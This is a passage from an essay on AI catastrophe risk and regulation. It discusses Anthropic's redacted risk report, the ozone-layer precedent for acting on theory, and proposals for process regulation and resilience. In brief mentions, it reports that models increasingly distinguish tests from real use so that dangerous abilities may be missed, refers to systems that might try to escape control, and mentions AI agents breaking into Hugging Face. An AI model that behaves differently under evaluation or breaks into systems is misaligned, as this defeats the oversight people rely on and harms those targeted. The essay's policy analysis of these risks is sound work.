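This reason is plausible, since Amodei says he fears a faster race. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets could give the same reason, and nobody can tell which motive mattered more without seeing the material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

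Anthropic didn't always use its power to redact. In October, three METR researchers reviewed another part of the company's August risk report, on misbehaviour in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal.

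*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, the company reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but less than double. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

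The public version was more reassuring than the full one, as it was when the Global Climate Coalition cut its guide to climate science, but the two versions differed much less this time. The Coalition removed rebuttals of theories it was promoting, while Anthropic left out some of its uncertainty about an estimate close to two. Anthropic also gave the full version to outsiders who were free to report the difference.

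The comparison also fits poorly with the view that the warnings are hype. If that view were right, Anthropic's private documents should be calmer than its public ones, but here the private version was slightly more alarming. A company trying to impress investors would have rounded 1.97 up. This is only one estimate in one report, but evidence of this kind could eventually show whether the companies believe what they say.

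For now, AI companies largely decide who sees the evidence. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

### An interested party can be right

Money doesn't determine what people say about AI catastrophe, since the two sides don't divide according to who has a stake in the industry.

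| | Has a financial stake in AI | Has little or no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of catastrophe | Dario Amodei, Evan Hubinger | Yoshua Bengio, Roman Yampolskiy |
| Doubts it, or doubts the evidence | Yann LeCun, Martin Casado, the founders of Mechanize | Steven Pinker, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and says he isn't worried, while Amodei runs a much larger one and says he is. People in the right-hand column have other interests, such as reputations and books to sell, but those can also encourage either view.

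Knowing a person's motive does tell us how much weight to give their word. Suppose a company that had seen real signs of danger would issue a warning 90 percent of the time, and a company that had seen none would do so 60 percent of the time, for the publicity. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 14 percent after hearing a warning. If companies would issue the warning whatever they had seen, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than fall. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a danger is imaginary because a warning was self-serving, or that it is real because a denial was. The listener has learned almost nothing from either statement and has to look at other evidence.

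Patrick O'Neil-Dunne of Rothmans had a filter cigarette to sell, so his rivals could fairly have called his 1958 statement about lung cancer a marketing stunt. But the statement was true, and anyone could have confirmed it from the published studies.

Google once dismissed research by a group of its critics because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony that Google was agreeing with their view that industry money warps research. Such bias often does appear across many studies, so researchers should disclose their funding and readers should be wary when a whole body of work favours its sponsor. But pointing to Oracle's funding didn't show that the research contained an error.

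Some politicians want governments to act on AI before it is clear who is sincere. City AM reports that in September 2026 the British MP Darren Jones wrote that opinions on AI ranged from fear of "the end of humanity" to complaints of "marketing hype", and that "either way, governments must now step in". He may be right, but the two possibilities call for different laws. If the companies' warnings are true, laws need to protect the public from their products, whereas if the warnings are hype, laws mainly need to protect investors.

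## Whether governments may act before harm is observed

People who argue about AI catastrophe often confuse what to believe about the danger with whether governments should act on it. The first question depends only on the evidence, but the second also depends on what burdens the action would impose, how much harm it might prevent, and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Tobacco companies merged the two when they argued that since the harm from smoking was unproven, nobody should regulate it. Some people who call AI risk skeptics deniers reason the other way, from a good argument for precautions to the conclusion that anyone who still doubts the danger has rejected evidence.

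### How much proof does an action need?

Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, and a law costing *C* would prevent a share *s* of that loss. On average, the law saves more than it costs if the probability of the disaster, *p*, is high enough:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*)

The table applies this to two laws against a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Law | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worth passing if the probability is above |
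|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report tests and accidents | $1 billion | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Developers must stop work | $200 billion | 90 percent | 22 percent |

A skeptic who puts the probability at 2 percent and a worrier who puts it at 30 percent should both support the reporting law. They will disagree about the halt, and only that decision depends on which of them has read the evidence correctly. Hill reasoned the same way when he asked for less evidence to restrict a morning sickness drug than to make people give up cigarettes.

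The formula is easy to abuse. If the loss is human extinction, someone can set *L* so high that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, and the same reasoning would have closed the Large Hadron Collider. The formula also ignores timing. Waiting a year matters little if the harm would be gradual and reversible and the year would bring better evidence, but it can matter a great deal if the harm would be sudden or would keep growing after people noticed it.

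### Banning spray cans on a theory

Governments regulated cigarettes only after researchers had counted deaths from smoking, but the United States acted to protect the ozone layer before anyone had measured any damage to it.

In the early 1970s companies were making nearly a million tons of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year for spray cans, refrigerators and foam. These chemicals are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out in the journal *Nature* where they would end up. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light from the sun is strong enough to break off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of that light:

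Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged from the second reaction and can start again. A single atom may destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before another chemical captures it. Molina and Rowland soon calculated that if companies went on releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year, the ozone layer would eventually thin by 7 to 13 percent, which would cause more skin cancer. CFCs last for decades, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

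CFC manufacturers replied that ozone depletion was only a hypothesis and asked for measurements showing a decline. But ozone varies so much between seasons and years that scientists would have needed many years to detect a fall of a few percent. DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, and it repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements. It did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it.

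The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer in 1976 and broadly supported it. Its central estimate was an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent, within a range of 2 to 20 percent, and it advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate anything that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger the public. This standard did not require observed damage. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use.

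Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could switch to propane and butane, which cost less, or sell roll-on deodorant instead. The government left refrigerators alone because no good substitute coolant existed. Few other countries went as far, and by the mid-1980s growth in other uses had pushed world production back up.

### The hole that nobody predicted

The predicted loss kept changing as chemists remeasured the reactions. The academy's estimate rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, and the problem was starting to look minor. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone above their station at Halley had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, to about 200. According to *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026),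 scientists now speak of a "hole" when the level is below 220 units.

Farman's team had found that about a third of the ozone over Antarctica was already disappearing each spring, and at lower altitudes than expected. No model had predicted this. The theory implied a loss of a few percent, spread over the whole planet and many decades, mostly in the upper stratosphere.

Modellers had considered only reactions between gases and had left out reactions on clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked in compounds that do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds of frozen particles form there, and on their surfaces these compounds turn into others that release free chlorine when the sun returns in spring. Susan Solomon and three colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

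In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators largely set aside the Antarctic ozone hole, because scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, solar activity or shifting winds had caused it. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole from southern Chile announced that ozone dropped sharply just where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose steeply.

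In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont thus kept a promise it had made 14 years earlier, and by then it expected to sell the replacements. The company was slow, but it changed its position when the evidence arrived, whereas the tobacco companies dismissed each new result.

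Every country has now ratified the treaty, and the ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency, put the 2025 hole's greatest ozone deficit at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather caused a greater loss in 2026, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, but the long-term recovery is still on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and factory leaks of CFC-like chemicals could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

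### What the ozone case supports

The United States was right to act on a theory in 1978, even though the theory was wrong about where, when and how fast ozone would disappear. Its core claim, that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, was correct, and that was enough to justify banning nonessential spray cans that used them. A critic who correctly identified the gap in the models before 1985 would still have been badly wrong to conclude that CFCs were safe.

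Ozone research does not support a general rule that unknown factors make a hazard worse. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could destroy much of the ozone layer. Later in the decade, chemists remeasured one of the reactions involved, and for a time the models predicted that such aircraft would slightly increase ozone.

Casper and colleagues use the ozone layer to argue for acting early on AI. They quote Oreskes and Conway's remark that the prediction of damage "motivated people to check" for it. The prediction did motivate much ozone research, but Farman's team found the hole in routine measurements that began at their station in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Their discovery is a good argument for collecting data on AI systems before anyone knows exactly what to look for.

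The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. Chemists could measure in a laboratory how quickly chlorine reacts with ozone, so each step of the theory had support before anyone tested the whole. Nobody can run a comparable test of the step from an AI system's unintended aims to a lasting loss of human control. The ozone theory also made numerical predictions that later measurements could contradict, and scientists knew how to correct those predictions when they remeasured a reaction. Researchers have no comparable experiment for correcting an estimated probability of AI catastrophe.

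The availability of substitutes may be the most important difference between the ozone case and AI. A spray can works as well with butane as with CFCs, but developers have no safe substitute for general intelligence, because customers pay for the same ability to plan and act without help that makes a system hard to control. CFCs also brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI. A government can cite the ozone case to show that it may act on a theory, but to justify a costly action such as halting AI development, it would need either a stronger theory or a much larger harm to prevent.

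### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that whether a shortage of evidence justifies delay depends on the kind of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a limited understanding of the risks can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. They argue the opposite for process regulation, because it produces the missing evidence.

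Casper and colleagues list 15 goals that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real. Developers would register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who expose violations. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

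Developers may avoid writing down risks unless they have to, which is one reason to require it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone suing the company. They want developers to have to keep such records, and courts to compare one developer's precautions with another's. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted such comparisons.

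Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that their rules would burden developers by saying that the largest ones have already promised to do much of what the rules require voluntarily. They answer the fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if lawmakers found the resulting information persuasive, which is what evidence-based policy means. The second reply is better. The first works well for registration, which is mostly paperwork, but an outside risk assessment could cost a small company a lot. Casper and colleagues would apply some rules only to systems above a certain cost or amount of computing, which would spare most small companies, though they concede that neither measures danger well.

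The spray can ban doesn't fit their distinction between process and substantive rules well. It was substantive and the evidence was thin, but it was still a good decision because it cost so little. A rule's cost and reversibility seem to matter more than whether it is about process. Process rules are usually cheap and reversible, so in practice the two tests often give the same result. But reporting alone would not have kept any chlorine out of the stratosphere. If reports about AI revealed a serious danger, somebody would still have to act on them while there was still time.

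### Evidence-based policy after the veto

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked three academics to find a better approach. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). One of its two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also led the article that Casper and colleagues criticised for demanding "a high evidentiary standard", but the California report does not call for waiting until harm is observed. It counts simulations, tests that try to make a system misbehave, historical comparisons and theoretical prediction as evidence. As an example of the last, Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it could cause extensive harm.

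How far a prediction can be trusted before it is tested depends on how well established the theory behind it is. In 1945 American physicists were confident enough in their uranium bomb to approve its use without a full test. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium design, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert first. The theory of AI catastrophe is much less settled than the theory behind either bomb.

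The California report uses tobacco and energy companies as cautionary cases. South Dakota considered requiring a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, but the tobacco companies lobbied for a single line of text, and a weaker federal law overrode the states' efforts. In 1980 an engineer warned a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could halt economic growth. Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from these cases that governments should require companies to disclose what they know about risks and have outsiders check it, an approach they call "trust but verify".

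They explicitly do not accuse AI companies of having the same motives. Many of these companies have asked for transparency and published safety policies, though it remains to be seen whether they will live up to them. Not having to settle the question of motive makes this comparison more useful than Yampolskiy's version, because a rule requiring companies to disclose their risk assessments is worthwhile whether or not the companies are honest.

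Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. It estimated that unchecked warming could cost the world at least 5 percent of its output each year, and perhaps 20 percent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent. If the cuts prevented all the damage, they would be worth making if the chance of that damage was above one in five on the lower estimate, or one in twenty on the higher. The review shows how to weigh an uncertain danger, but nobody has comparable estimates of the damage from AI or the cost of preventing it, so the same calculation can't be done for AI.

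In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. The law mostly regulates process, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. It also protects employees who report safety concerns.

Bommasani and his earlier co-authors have since conceded that companies sometimes use calls for evidence to justify inaction. They mention that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies and that oil companies repeatedly misled the public about what their own reports predicted. They still defend evidence-based policy, but say policymakers "should not remain idle" while evidence is thin. They want governments to encourage testing before release, protect independent researchers from legal threats, and track harm once systems are in use. They have also disclosed industry ties that the earlier article left out, such as Fei-Fei Li's ties to World Labs.

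This is close in substance to what Casper and colleagues want. The main difference is that Bommasani's group worries more about rules that turn out to be useless. The group also suggests that governments decide in advance which evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear could still agree on what to do if it did. DuPont's promise had this form, but the company never defined the evidence that would make it stop, and it remained the judge of whether anyone had supplied it.

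The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, which deliberately recommends no particular policy.

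The dilemma is less severe than its name suggests because governments have more than two options. They can require reports now, specify what would trigger stricter rules, and set a date on which the first rules expire. An ineffective reporting rule wastes some money until somebody repeals it. Waiting has its own risk because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could release a system with dangerous abilities that their tests had missed.

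### Can scientists agree in time?

Some researchers doubt that good evidence will arrive before it is needed. One of them, Irving (2026), puts the chance that everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. If he is right about the timing, waiting for a consensus means accepting the risk. But his argument also makes his figure hard to check, so it cannot settle how burdensome a precaution governments should take.

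In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR takes a middle view. She is very worried about AI catastrophe, but she defends the slow standards that make it hard to establish scientifically. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Such rules delay recognition of the truth. She estimates that about 80 years passed between Arrhenius's calculation and anything like a scientific consensus on warming. But the rules also allow people who began with very different opinions to agree on what the evidence has established.

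She therefore has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, although she disagrees with them about the danger. She thinks that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful AI regulation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to lower the standard of proof for AI alone, because any official could use a rule that allows action on speculation, including officials whose speculations are worse.

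Cotra also thinks the same standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from later that year, the experiment failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on. They did not want to risk doing their normal tasks without AI.

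She says that evidence about AI risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer or that greenhouse gases warm the climate. She still hopes that researchers can agree on enough to support serious technical standards. They used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and both have now happened. She even suggests that the speed of AI could make agreement easier than it was for tobacco, because new evidence arrives so quickly. That seems optimistic, because fast progress also makes findings out of date sooner, as METR's trial shows. Doll and Hill could follow the same doctors for years because cigarettes hardly changed.

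*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of where AI researchers around the world agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers that would generate evidence about AI's risks.

After the break-ins of 2026, many people wanted independent inspectors to verify that AI companies were keeping their safety promises. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that there is not yet enough to verify, because the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists who gain less than company employees from faster progress can judge it. Publication would also let readers tell which investigators were competent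 and which were too friendly to the companies.

Less than two months later, METR's own assessment of Anthropic failed to meet this standard because of the company's redactions. A voluntary arrangement lets the developer decide how much outsiders see, so the openness Cotra wants may have to be required by law.

### Preparing without a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor have moved some way from the position that Casper and colleagues criticised. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and place it on a chart with two axes. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, habits and the time organisations need to change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They think that many AI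 executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the first seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from AI take only the second seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. This is a better response to a speculative danger than asking the people who warn of it for proof, because Kapoor and colleagues are trying to get the evidence themselves and have said what they are looking for.

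Their main proposal is resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever an AI system does. They describe it as the most neglected protection against AI's risks. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely only on training those models well. Stronger computer security, for example, would help against human criminals, careless AI agents and an AI system trying to gain power, so a government could justify paying for it without deciding how likely each threat is.

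Their argument about bottlenecks is stronger for AI's benefits than for its dangers. They point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, because regulators and patients need to know that a drug is safe. A harmful agent doesn't have to wait for approval, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the company to adopt them first. Better security might have kept them out, though, and the case for better security doesn't depend on a theory of AI catastrophe.
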